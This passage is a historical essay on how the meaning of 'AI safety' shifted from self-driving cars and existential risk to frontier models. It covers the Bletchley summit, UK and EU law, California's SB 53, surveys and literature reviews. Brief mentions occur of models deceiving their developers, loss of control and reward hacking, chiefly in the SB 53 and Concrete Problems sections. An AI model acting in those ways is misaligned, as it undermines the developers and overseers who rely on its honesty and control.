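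The term "existential safety" spread, but its meaning varied. Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes any catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, whereas Critch and Krueger had limited it to extinction because that was easier to agree on. Burden et al. applied the term to the field's whole history, including the decades before anyone had coined it. Krueger later wrote that people had popularized it to counter the dilution of "AI safety". In his view, researchers had adopted "AI safety" around 2015 as a broad and respectable label. When he joined Britain's AI Safety Institute as a research director, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, was happy to be an AI safety researcher but did not use the term "existential safety" for his work.

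### Cars among the other reasons

The bluntest statement that cars were the problem comes from an online discussion after chatbots had become popular. Krueger had complained that his colleagues treated "alignment" and "existential safety" as synonyms. A commenter replied that "existential safety" had a problem too, because people shortened it to "AI safety", which "often in practice means 'self driving cars'". This is close to a direct report that cars were the default meaning, but the commenter gave no example of anyone misunderstanding and added that the term also overlapped with "community safety", which deals with things like harassment.

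Another participant replied that this might have been true four years earlier, but that researchers at the leading laboratories now rarely worked on self-driving cars. The participant thought the association "was not that bad", since car engineers had been trying to make systems extremely reliable, which is also useful for preventing larger disasters.

Some people wanted a new name for reasons other than self-driving cars. The contributor who started *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"* understood that researchers preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to mean ethical and security concerns about AI in general, and did not mention cars. On this account, the new name excluded biased lending decisions and hacked systems at least as much as crashes.

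Nate Soares of MIRI objected to safety as a goal. He worried that people would aim for an AI that was safe but useless, or think that safety meant never taking risks. He used a threshold from Yudkowsky, under which an advanced AI counts as "safe" if deploying it has no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought anyone who could get that far with a useful system would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the danger much further. Car regulators, who start from one death per 100 million miles, would not call such a system safe. Soares therefore had good reason to avoid a word that suggested their standards, whether or not his listeners were thinking of cars.

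The new names are some evidence of how outsiders understood "AI safety", but they don't show that outsiders thought of cars in particular, since each name would also have excluded drones or credit scoring. The complaints about the misunderstanding come almost entirely from a few websites where people worried about extinction talked to one another, so they show how members of one community thought others understood the phrase. The members who were annoyed by the misunderstanding also had the most reason to write about it.

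### The case for keeping "AI safety"

Some people in the same community preferred "AI safety". James Miller, who teaches undergraduates at Smith College about the economics of future technology, found it far clearer to people unfamiliar with the subject. The contributor who had asked the question agreed that simpler language might be better for students. A student who first thinks of a car still understands that the subject is preventing harm, and a teacher can build on that.

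*Branding*, a post arguing for "AGI safety", made a similar case about officials. It said that engineers, politicians and military leaders "perk up" at the word "safety" because they know of safety engineering, whereas "alignment" means nothing to them at first. On this view, the link with cars and aircraft was an advantage. The post also argued that the field needed a broader word than "alignment", because some useful work, such as confining a machine during tests or forecasting when it might arrive, has little to do with the machine's goals. One commenter had heard from a friend that military leaders disliked "safety", since their business was making some people unsafe. Another replied that DARPA, which had run the driverless races, had programmes called Safe Genes, Safe Documents and Safe Autonomy.

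"Alignment" was also as ambiguous as the term it replaced. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, a contributor objected that human values had produced war and slavery, so aligning a machine with them was not obviously good. Language models caused a bigger difficulty. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explained that GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT, only predicted the next piece of text. It could correctly continue a list of English fruits with their French names, but it did not reliably follow an instruction to translate. Companies used alignment techniques to turn such models into products, and researchers who had dismissed the subject as nonsense took it up almost immediately.

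Many of them then used "alignment" for getting a model to do what its users want, including tasks it had failed only because it lacked the ability. Some people on the forums complained that their word had been diluted, and others proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", a joke name that nobody could apply to improving a chatbot. Christiano sympathized with the joke but not the complaint, and replied that "alignment" had never meant only preventing extinction and that its early users had defined it badly.

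Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described "AI alignment" as more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk. Some years later, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

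## The 2023 AI Safety Summit and the frontier-model meaning

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, at about the time Critch and Krueger proposed "existential safety". On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of models like GPT-3's successors, and called it the "AI Safety Summit", with no qualifier. The organisers of the 2016 Carnegie Mellon workshop had also used "safety" without a qualifier, but they meant the reliability of systems in use or close to it.

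### From GPT-3 to the summer of 2023

GPT-3, a large language model, had learned only to predict text, but it could draft an email, answer a history question or write simple code without separate training for each task. People who write safety rules for cars can start from what a car is for, but nobody could list everything people might do with a language model.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was free and needed no technical skill. The self-driving car's main advantage as an example had been that people could picture it, and now they could picture a chatbot too. AI100 had expected self-driving cars to shape public opinion of AI, but those that BMW and Ford had promised for 2021 hadn't arrived, and most people tried a chatbot before they tried a self-driving car.

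On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning. Yann LeCun, who had signed the much milder open letter of 2015, did not. Like that letter, the statement did not contain the word "safety", but any news report that named the Center also put "AI safety" close to "extinction".

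The companies adopted the vocabulary in July. On 21 July seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing new models for biological and cybersecurity risks before release. Most of the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. None concerned driving, although Amazon owned the driverless-taxi company Zoox and Google's parent company owned Waymo. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe development of their most advanced models.

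### How "frontier AI" became a category

*Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post, looks for the origin of the phrase in dictionaries, newspapers and academic journals. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of "frontier" as an adjective for advanced technology dates from 1955 and is about guided missiles. "Frontier AI" began to appear in the news in 2018, often in Chinese sources. That March, *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train people for "key and frontier AI-related science issues", and in April *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In both examples, "frontier" describes research rather than a type of model, and neither writer was warning of danger.

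The phrase became the name of a category in July 2023, and within four months it had three definitions:

- Markus Anderljung and colleagues, a few of them from OpenAI, published "Frontier AI Regulation" on 6 July. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.
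- The Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.
- The British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

Whether even GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that summer, counts as a frontier model depends on the definition. The first requires judging whether GPT-4 could be dangerous. The second, taken literally, excludes it, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing models. The third included it in 2023 but would have excluded it as better models appeared. The software in a self-driving car meets none of the three definitions because it only drives.

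In an argument about the summit, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who studies the governance of new technology, complained that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches risks from AI, asked for a source and pointed out that most of the July paper's authors did not work at OpenAI. The phrase was in use by 2018, so OpenAI did not invent it in 2023. But Stilgoe's complaint about influence doesn't depend on who coined the phrase, because the government adopted a definition that people from OpenAI had helped to write.

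British officials adopted the frontier-model meaning of "AI safety" in stages. In April 2023 they announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". By September they had renamed it the "Frontier AI Taskforce" and were describing its subject in almost the same words that Anderljung and two co-authors had used in July. At the summit they turned it into the "AI Safety Institute". Its main job, examining the most advanced models, stayed much the same throughout. Autumn 2023 is therefore the best date for the change, at least in government, because officials by then thought "AI safety" was an adequate name for work on frontier models.

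In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, the UK government wrote that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and was best understood as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological or economic. A self-driving car crash fits this definition, but the summit would focus on the misuse of advanced models (for example, in a biological attack) and the loss of control over them. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other national and international processes.

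Critics objected to this choice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system, including those already causing harm. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked at the time of the summit whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures doesn't also face an existential threat. In 2016, by contrast, an attendee at Carnegie Mellon had complained that hardly anybody took long-term risk seriously.

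The critics did not ask for self-driving cars to return to the agenda. Stilgoe, who had led a research project on driverless cars, spoke at a fringe event the day before the summit, but its topics were climate, justice, education, policing, workers' rights, democracy, governance, misinformation, creativity and privacy.

### A summit and a bill in the same week

Driverless cars were in the news in the weeks before the summit. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it thought the company had misrepresented safety information. The summit began at Bletchley Park a week later, and its declaration does not mention self-driving cars.

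The British government was about to legislate on self-driving cars. On 7 November, five days after the summit, the King set out its plans for the new session of Parliament (UK government, *The King's Speech 2023*, 2023). Among the economic measures, he announced a legal framework for the "safe commercial development" of industries such as self-driving vehicles. Much later, in a section on foreign policy, between passages on climate change and forthcoming conferences, he promised that Britain would keep leading international discussions to ensure that AI "is developed safely". The Automated Vehicles Bill reached the House of Lords on 8 November, according to the law firm Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act* (2023).

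Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, regretted in the committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) that the government had not announced an AI bill. His committee had asked for a short one to update regulators' powers. Clark evidently did not count a law on self-driving cars as a law on AI, though the committee's predecessor had discussed both subjects in one report seven years earlier.

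The table compares the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which the UK Parliament passed on 20 May 2024, with the summit's agreement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| | Bletchley Declaration | Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it covers | Mainly the most capable general-purpose models | Road vehicles that can drive without anybody monitoring them |
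| Standard of safety | None yet; signatories would work on "appropriate evaluation metrics" | At least that of careful and competent human drivers |
| Who is responsible | Everybody, but developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" | A named company for each authorised vehicle |
| Penalties | None | Fines, loss of authorisation, and up to 14 years in prison for the worst concealment of safety information |
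| Mention of the other subject | "Transport", once, in a list of fields that use AI | No mention of AI in Parts 1 to 4, which cover authorisation, criminal liability, investigation and marketing |

The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the declaration wanted AI to be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", but did not specify how safe it had to be. They traced the risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". "Alignment", the word MIRI had adopted in 2014, was now in an agreement between governments. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought that serious, "even catastrophic", harm was possible.

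*Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, stated that frontier AI at the time meant mainly large language models. The summit's definition also covered some narrow systems that could cause harm, which might seem to include self-driving cars, but the paper excluded even DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as too narrow.

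In the Act, "safely" has a legal meaning that a minister must apply to each type of vehicle:

1. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it or watching the road in order to step in at once.
2. It travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if the risk of its committing a traffic offence is acceptably low.
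3. To judge what is acceptable, the minister must use a published statement of safety principles. These must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads in Britain overall.
4. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the statement before the minister can authorise any vehicle.

This is how safety engineers think of acceptable risk, which they judge for a stated use. A car might pass the test on motorways but fail in a city centre. Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026* quotes the lawyer Brian Wong, who noted that the comparison with careful and competent drivers was not in the original bill.

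Under the first step, neither of the best-known fatal crashes would have involved a self-driving vehicle, because Joshua Brown and the operator in the Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg were both supposed to be watching the road. The Act does deal with Brown's mistake, by making it a crime to advertise a car in a way that could confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which has to keep it up to the standard. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If a vehicle can complete a journey with nobody ready to take the wheel, a licensed operator must also look out for problems. A person who sits ready to take over is not guilty of an offence if the car drives itself dangerously. Independent inspectors will investigate crashes without assigning blame.

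The Bletchley summit allocated responsibility much more loosely. According to the UK government's statement on model testing, governments were responsible for the overall framework in their countries, and those who deploy or use frontier systems shared responsibility for using them safely.

Britain's domestic measures are a better guide to whether it took self-driving cars more seriously than frontier models, since an agreement among 28 countries can never be as exact as a statute. Britain created a licensing system with criminal penalties for self-driving cars, while the institute it created for frontier models could test them but had no legal power to stop a release.

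Officials and politicians also discussed the two subjects separately. The summit's organisers described "making transport safer and cleaner" as one of the opportunities of AI. Lord Davies of Gower, the minister who opened the main Lords debate on the bill, spoke at length about safety without mentioning AI, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *2nd reading* (2023). Another peer briefly mentioned vehicles "with artificial intelligence and smart sensors", according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2023).

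When the bill became law, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024) praised the potential of "both the self-driving vehicle and AI sectors", treating them as separate industries. It also reported that Wayve, a British self-driving company, had just raised more than $1 billion to develop its "AI technology". Carmakers had rarely mentioned AI in 2019, and although it helped them raise money by 2024, they still discussed safety in terms of road safety.

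### Where car safety went

The EU separated the two subjects in law. The Commission's 2020 White Paper illustrated a safety risk with a self-driving car that misreads the road, but the AI Act of 2024 mostly leaves such cars to other legislation. Under the Act, AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product normally counts as high-risk, and its maker has to manage risks, check the training data, keep records and let people oversee the system. Legislators exempted AI in road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft from nearly all these duties. They instead amended the vehicle approval laws to make the Commission take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for cars.

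As a result, a safety component in the AI that manages a city's traffic falls under the AI Act, while the software that drives a car through that traffic falls mainly under vehicle law. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk".

Car engineers wrote their own rules for machine learning. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, "Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence", a provisional specification that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by an AI component's inadequate results, mistakes in its development, or hardware failures. It adds to the older standards for faulty parts and for systems that cause harm while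 working as designed. Engineers still have to trace a hazard to a component and collect evidence for a safety case, as the carmakers had proposed in 2019.

In regulation, the dates suggest that cars lost the term "AI safety" because car regulators had already taken on the problem, rather than because language models took over the term. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the Act implements the recommendations of a four-year review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. The commissions held their first consultation in November 2018 and published 75 recommendations in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. Britain would almost certainly have passed much the same Act without ChatGPT.

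But the regulators had seldom called this work "AI safety", so the phrase's new meaning affected them little. People outside the car industry who had linked the phrase with cars had mostly needed an example, and language models became a more familiar one. This was a kind of takeover, but models replaced cars as an illustration and did not push car engineers out of a field they had occupied. If they had, the engineers would probably have stopped using the vocabulary of AI after 2022. Instead, ISO put "safety" and "artificial intelligence" together in a title a year after the summit.

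Self-driving car safety had been absorbed, but it was still unsolved. During the Lords debate, Baroness Bowles considered how long it would take to prove that automated cars were safer than human drivers. She thought a convincing comparison would need 10 billion miles, the distance over which people cause 50 deaths at a rate of five per billion miles. She estimated that the 100 to 500 suitable vehicles in Britain would take 20 to 100 years to cover it. This was too optimistic by a factor of ten, since even at 100,000 miles a year each, they would need 200 to 1,000 years. Kalra and Paddock had reached a similarly discouraging result in 2016.

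In the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a June consultation on the safety principles, officials rejected a numerical target for the same reason. They did not expect enough cars on British roads in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant results. They found the American evidence more encouraging. Waymo's research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. That distance is enough to measure injuries, but it is only about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock had calculated was needed to measure deaths. The officials also warned that results from one company might not apply to others or to Britain.

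They therefore proposed to judge cars by how they behave. Ten draft principles would require a car, among other things, to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, take care around vulnerable road users and stay within the limits of its design. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had wanted cars to be better than careful and competent drivers. The department answered that nobody had defined such a standard, and that asking for more than a planned United Nations regulation would delay the benefits. It expected that regulation, which requires a safety case, to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The consultation's section headed "Artificial intelligence" is about using AI to read the responses.

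According to the headline of the 2024 press release, self-driving vehicles would be on British roads by 2026. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK government planned to have the detailed rules ready by the second half of 2027.

### "Safety" stretches and loses its place

The narrow use of "AI safety" at Bletchley did not last long in the United States. Harris set out a much broader American approach during the summit, and the new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills. In March 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the phrase now covered everything from human extinction to biased algorithms. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founders as Black men, and conservatives were attacking "woke AI". Some people in the industry feared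 that work on biological weapons risks would suffer if "AI safety" also referred to arguments about diversity.

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects and needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also thought people should be more precise and say "deepfakes" if they meant deepfakes. Albergotti agreed and pointed to the American workplace safety agency, which protects people from injury but doesn't handle discrimination or retrain those who lose their jobs.

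Albergotti had written that for most of the past decade, only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the term. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British were the ones trying to change it. Neither mentioned cars in this disagreement about the recent past.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the two meanings. In the Blueprint, as in conventional safety science, safety meant keeping risks acceptably low in ordinary use, though the Blueprint counted discrimination among the harms. In SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, it meant preventing a model from causing mass deaths or enormous financial damage. A system could meet either definition and fail the other. Wang argued that "AI safety" was a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups work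 together without agreeing on exactly what it means.

Two governments then dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept funding alignment research, so it had not given up on loss of control. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Both changes addressed the worry Albergotti had reported, that "safety" had come to include political arguments about speech and fairness.

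State legislators kept the word "safety" and applied it to frontier models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but a year later signed a milder law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures somebody and a model deceiving its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has "AI safety" in its full name, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, and also covers developers of frontier models.

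California regulates driverless taxis separately, through its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission. If a driverless taxi killed a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company would have to report the collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles but would have nothing to report under SB 53.

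## How common the car meaning was, and which meaning came first

Laws, summits and workshop programmes show what particular groups meant by "AI safety", but nobody appears to have published a count of how often people in general used the term to mean self-driving cars. Researchers have instead measured what the public worries about, what machine learning researchers want more of, and how many papers deal with safety. These figures are less useful than they could be because the studies' designers decided beforehand how to categorise cars.

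### What the surveys measured

In June 2018, less than three months after Elaine Herzberg's death, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. They explained AI to each respondent with examples from a list of 14 current uses, such as translation, spam filters and plagiarism checks. Driving was not on the list. It came up only later, among 13 "governance challenges" that technology companies and governments might have to manage. Three of the 13 concerned safety in some sense:

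- **Autonomous vehicles.** Make sure they are safe for passengers, other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
- **Value alignment.** Make sure AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". The example of what could go wrong was a system that physically harms people while doing the job it was programmed to do.
- **Critical AI systems failure.** Prevent accidents in military systems or in infrastructure such as power grids, highways and hospital networks that could kill at least a tenth of humanity.

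Each respondent saw five of the 13 challenges, so about 770 people rated each one. On average they thought every challenge at least "somewhat important". They put self-driving cars and value alignment in the same middle group, a little less likely to affect large numbers of Americans than data privacy or cyberattacks. Critical failures ranked lower still, and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people gave them lower importance ratings because they thought such disasters unlikely. Respondents expected most challenges to affect more people abroad than at home, and self-driving cars were one of two exceptions.

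So Americans were about as worried about unsafe cars as about misaligned machines. But Zhang and Dafoe did not ask what respondents understood by "AI safety", and the phrase does not appear in their questions about these challenges. The two meanings are also hard to separate in their value-alignment item, since someone reading about a machine that injures people while doing its work could easily have pictured a car.

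The following year, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers directly about AI safety in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They wrote to 3,030 people with papers at the leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Only 3% had never heard of the concept, and 15% had worked on it.

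The questionnaire told these respondents that AI safety meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at acting as their operators intend. That definition could cover both an engineer's work on pedestrian detection, which is partly about robustness, and a researcher's worry that systems which don't act as intended could cause extinction. The safety of autonomous vehicles was a separate item elsewhere in the survey, and researchers ranked it among their five most important challenges, as the public had. The survey therefore can't show how many of the 68% were thinking about cars.

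A 2016 survey of the same community had found only 47% in favour of a higher priority. It defined AI safety differently, as research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Its examples were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, long-term existential risk, formal verification and public policy. Zhang and colleagues warned that the new wording might explain some of the increase. If so, a broader definition that left out extinction as an example may have won over some researchers, as supporters of a broad label had hoped.

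Research on public attitudes to driverless vehicles is a separate literature with its own vocabulary. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, treats driverless vehicles as their own domain, in which researchers mostly ask about perceived risk and willingness to accept the technology. In one of the studies, a 2017 survey about a planned driverless metro in Sydney, many respondents were concerned about safety and reliability. They were worried about the safety of an automated system, but only a generous reading would count their concerns as uses of "AI safety".

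### Where literature reviews put the cars

Four studies have measured research on AI safety on a large scale. They can be compared by how each would count a hypothetical paper about teaching a car's cameras to recognise pedestrians in fog.

Juric and colleagues searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. The terms included "AI safety", "safe AI", "adversarial examples", "value alignment" and "reward hacking", but none were about driving or vehicles. Their search would miss the fog paper unless it used one of these phrases. If the paper discussed adversarial examples, it would be counted under adversarial robustness, and readers could not tell from that category that it was about a car.

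The choice of terms also moved some of the superintelligence literature into AI ethics, which Juric and colleagues treated as a branch of AI safety. A paper counted towards AI ethics if it mentioned "friendly AI", or "existential risk" together with AI. They found a marked increase in research from 2015 and attributed the growth in the strongest topics mainly to near-term applications, listing transport first among their examples. That is a hint that cars mattered, but they gave no figure for cars.

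Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched more broadly in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search, which they finished on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following the references of 11 influential papers.

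They then read these 2,783 papers and kept 383. To be kept, a paper had to be mainly about AI, give the need for safe AI as a motive, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application. The search could easily have found the fog paper, since authors often call their methods robust, but the third rule would have removed it if its lessons applied only to driving. The second rule would have removed many papers that aimed to make roads safer with AI, the goal of most of the car research that Nascimento and colleagues reviewed in 2019. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not report how many papers each rule removed. The 2,400 discarded papers would be a good place to start looking for papers about cars.

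Two more recent studies used language models to sort papers from major conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of their keywords for safety or ethics. A model then read the titles and abstracts and cut the set to 6,442 papers. They instructed it to reject any paper that was "merely an application of AI to another domain". The keywords included four fields of application, all on the ethics side (healthcare, criminal justice, employment and education), but not transport.

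Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations among safety and ethics researchers stayed within one group. Their two categories leave out people who certify brakes and flight controls, even though those people used the word "safety" before either group did.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the latest count, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. The paper studies how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro deliberately used the narrow definition common in the leading AI companies' safety policies, which covers research on the misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems. By this definition, safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers), when it overtook ethics research. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpreting models,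 attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to be aligned.

Silva and Oduro put the robustness of "narrow vision models" in a separate class, reliability, so that ordinary improvements in accuracy would not count as safety. The fog paper and the 2017 work on altered stop signs would both fall under reliability, though many people at the time regarded the stop-sign work as a safety result. The same sort of attack on a language model would count as safety.

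| Study | Papers covered | Fate of the fog paper |
|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three databases, 1985–2019 | Missed, unless it used one of the search phrases |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 of 2,783 found by November 2023 | Found, then rejected if useful only for driving |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 of 102,329, 2020–2025 | Rejected as an application of AI |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290, 2020–2025 | Counted as reliability |

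Each of these decisions was sensible for its purpose, since someone reviewing methods has little use for papers on lane markings. But anyone who relied on these studies would conclude that cars had never had much to do with AI safety, when the studies had excluded most of the papers about them. The last two studies also begin in 2020, after the period covered here. Counts of workshop papers do include cars, and about a quarter of those papers dealt with driving, but the workshops were small and safety engineers organised some of them.

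### A count that would answer the question

News archives would be the best source, because journalists write for readers with no special knowledge. Searchers have already traced the phrase "frontier AI" through newspapers in this way. For "AI safety" the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Collect every article from 2015 to 2019 that contains the phrase, from a fixed list of general newspapers, and do the same separately for trade magazines and government documents.
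2. Set aside the uses with a qualifier, such as "long-term AI safety".
3. Draw a random sample from each year. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the sample needs 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² passages, which is about 385. Five years would need about 1,925.
4. Give two people the surrounding paragraph without its date, and have each replace "AI safety" with "the safety of self-driving cars". If the passage still means the same thing, it counts as a car use.
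5. Check how often the two agree, and sort the remaining passages into other machines, extinction, bias and so on.

The replacement in step 4 is needed because an article can mention cars but use "AI safety" in a wider sense. "AI safety covers everything from self-driving cars to superintelligence" fails the test, although a search for both terms would count it. The step would also remove articles about how AI will make driving safer. At two minutes a passage, the newspaper sample would take each reader about 64 hours.

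If more than half of the unqualified uses passed, there would be a strong case that cars were the default meaning among journalists. If a quarter passed, cars would be a leading example. Either result would be better evidence about writers than about readers. Measuring readers' understanding would have required asking a sample of people in 2017 what came to mind when they heard "AI safety", without defining it. It is too late to do that now, because ChatGPT could have affected how people remember what they thought then.

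Internet search records would be easier to collect but weaker evidence. They show how interest in a phrase rises and falls, but not what people meant by it. Still, a jump in searches for "AI safety" in the week after Herzberg's death would suggest that people connected the two, and no jump would suggest that they thought of the crash in other terms.

### The label that grew to include cars

Without a count, the argument about which meaning came first rests on dated documents and people's memories. David Krueger says that when people in his community adopted "AI safety" around 2015, they made concern about extinction respectable by widening the subject to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. On his account, cars were a late addition to a term that was really about preventing extinction, and "AI safety" later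 went back to being shorthand for that.

The dates mostly fit. MIRI's founders did not use the word "safety" at first. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, their mission in 2000 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The timeline calls 2000 to 2012 the birth of AI safety organisations, but that heading was written later, so it is not evidence of what anyone said at the time. By January 2015 CSER was calling Bostrom and Yudkowsky "AI safety researchers", and Andrew Critch's recollection of when the phrase became respectable agrees with Krueger's.

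Krueger's date needs correcting, because Roman Yampolskiy had put "safety" in titles before then. He used it for his chapter on AI safety engineering and for a 2013 paper with Fox, "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", which Juric and colleagues list among their general surveys. Some people worried about AGI were already borrowing the engineers' vocabulary, and there is no sign that self-driving cars prompted them to.

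The evidence about motive is weaker. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* broadened the subject, but its main example was a cleaning robot, and it did not focus on cars.

A better example is the proposal, from about 2017, to say "AI accidents", which used a car crash to lead sceptics towards the paperclip machine. One forum proposal can't show why a whole community had changed its vocabulary two years earlier, and Krueger presents the motive as his own interpretation.

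Roytburg and Miller tell a similar story but leave out the motive. They trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and treat the 2016 paper as the point at which philosophical worries became a technical programme. They match side effects with the paperclip machine, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight with the task of supervising a superintelligence. They do not match safe exploration or distributional shift with any philosophical worry. Those two problems apply most directly to the crashes of Uber's and Tesla's cars. Both clearly come from the difficulty of getting machine learning to work outside the laboratory, so a history that begins with philosophers explains only part of the list.

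### The engineers' concept and its spread

Fearnley and Habli, who work on the safety of critical systems at the University of York, start instead with the safety engineers' definition and trace how the idea has stretched since people applied it to AI. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that ideas about harm tend to widen over time in two directions.

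Haslam's standard example is bullying. In the 1970s psychologists used the word for children who repeatedly and deliberately picked on somebody weaker. The word later spread to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, and he calls this vertical creep. It also spread to new kinds of behaviour in new places, such as shunning a colleague at work or harassing somebody online, and he calls this horizontal creep.

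Fearnley and Habli find that the idea of safety in AI has widened in two ways. It now includes harms milder than injury or trauma, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot, and two new kinds of concern, systemic injustice and existential risk. To show how wide it had become, they cite the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the Bletchley summit that the idea of safety in its declaration covered "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli think technology drove much of this widening. A nuclear power station has clear boundaries and a limited set of ways to fail, whereas a chatbot talks to millions of people about anything.

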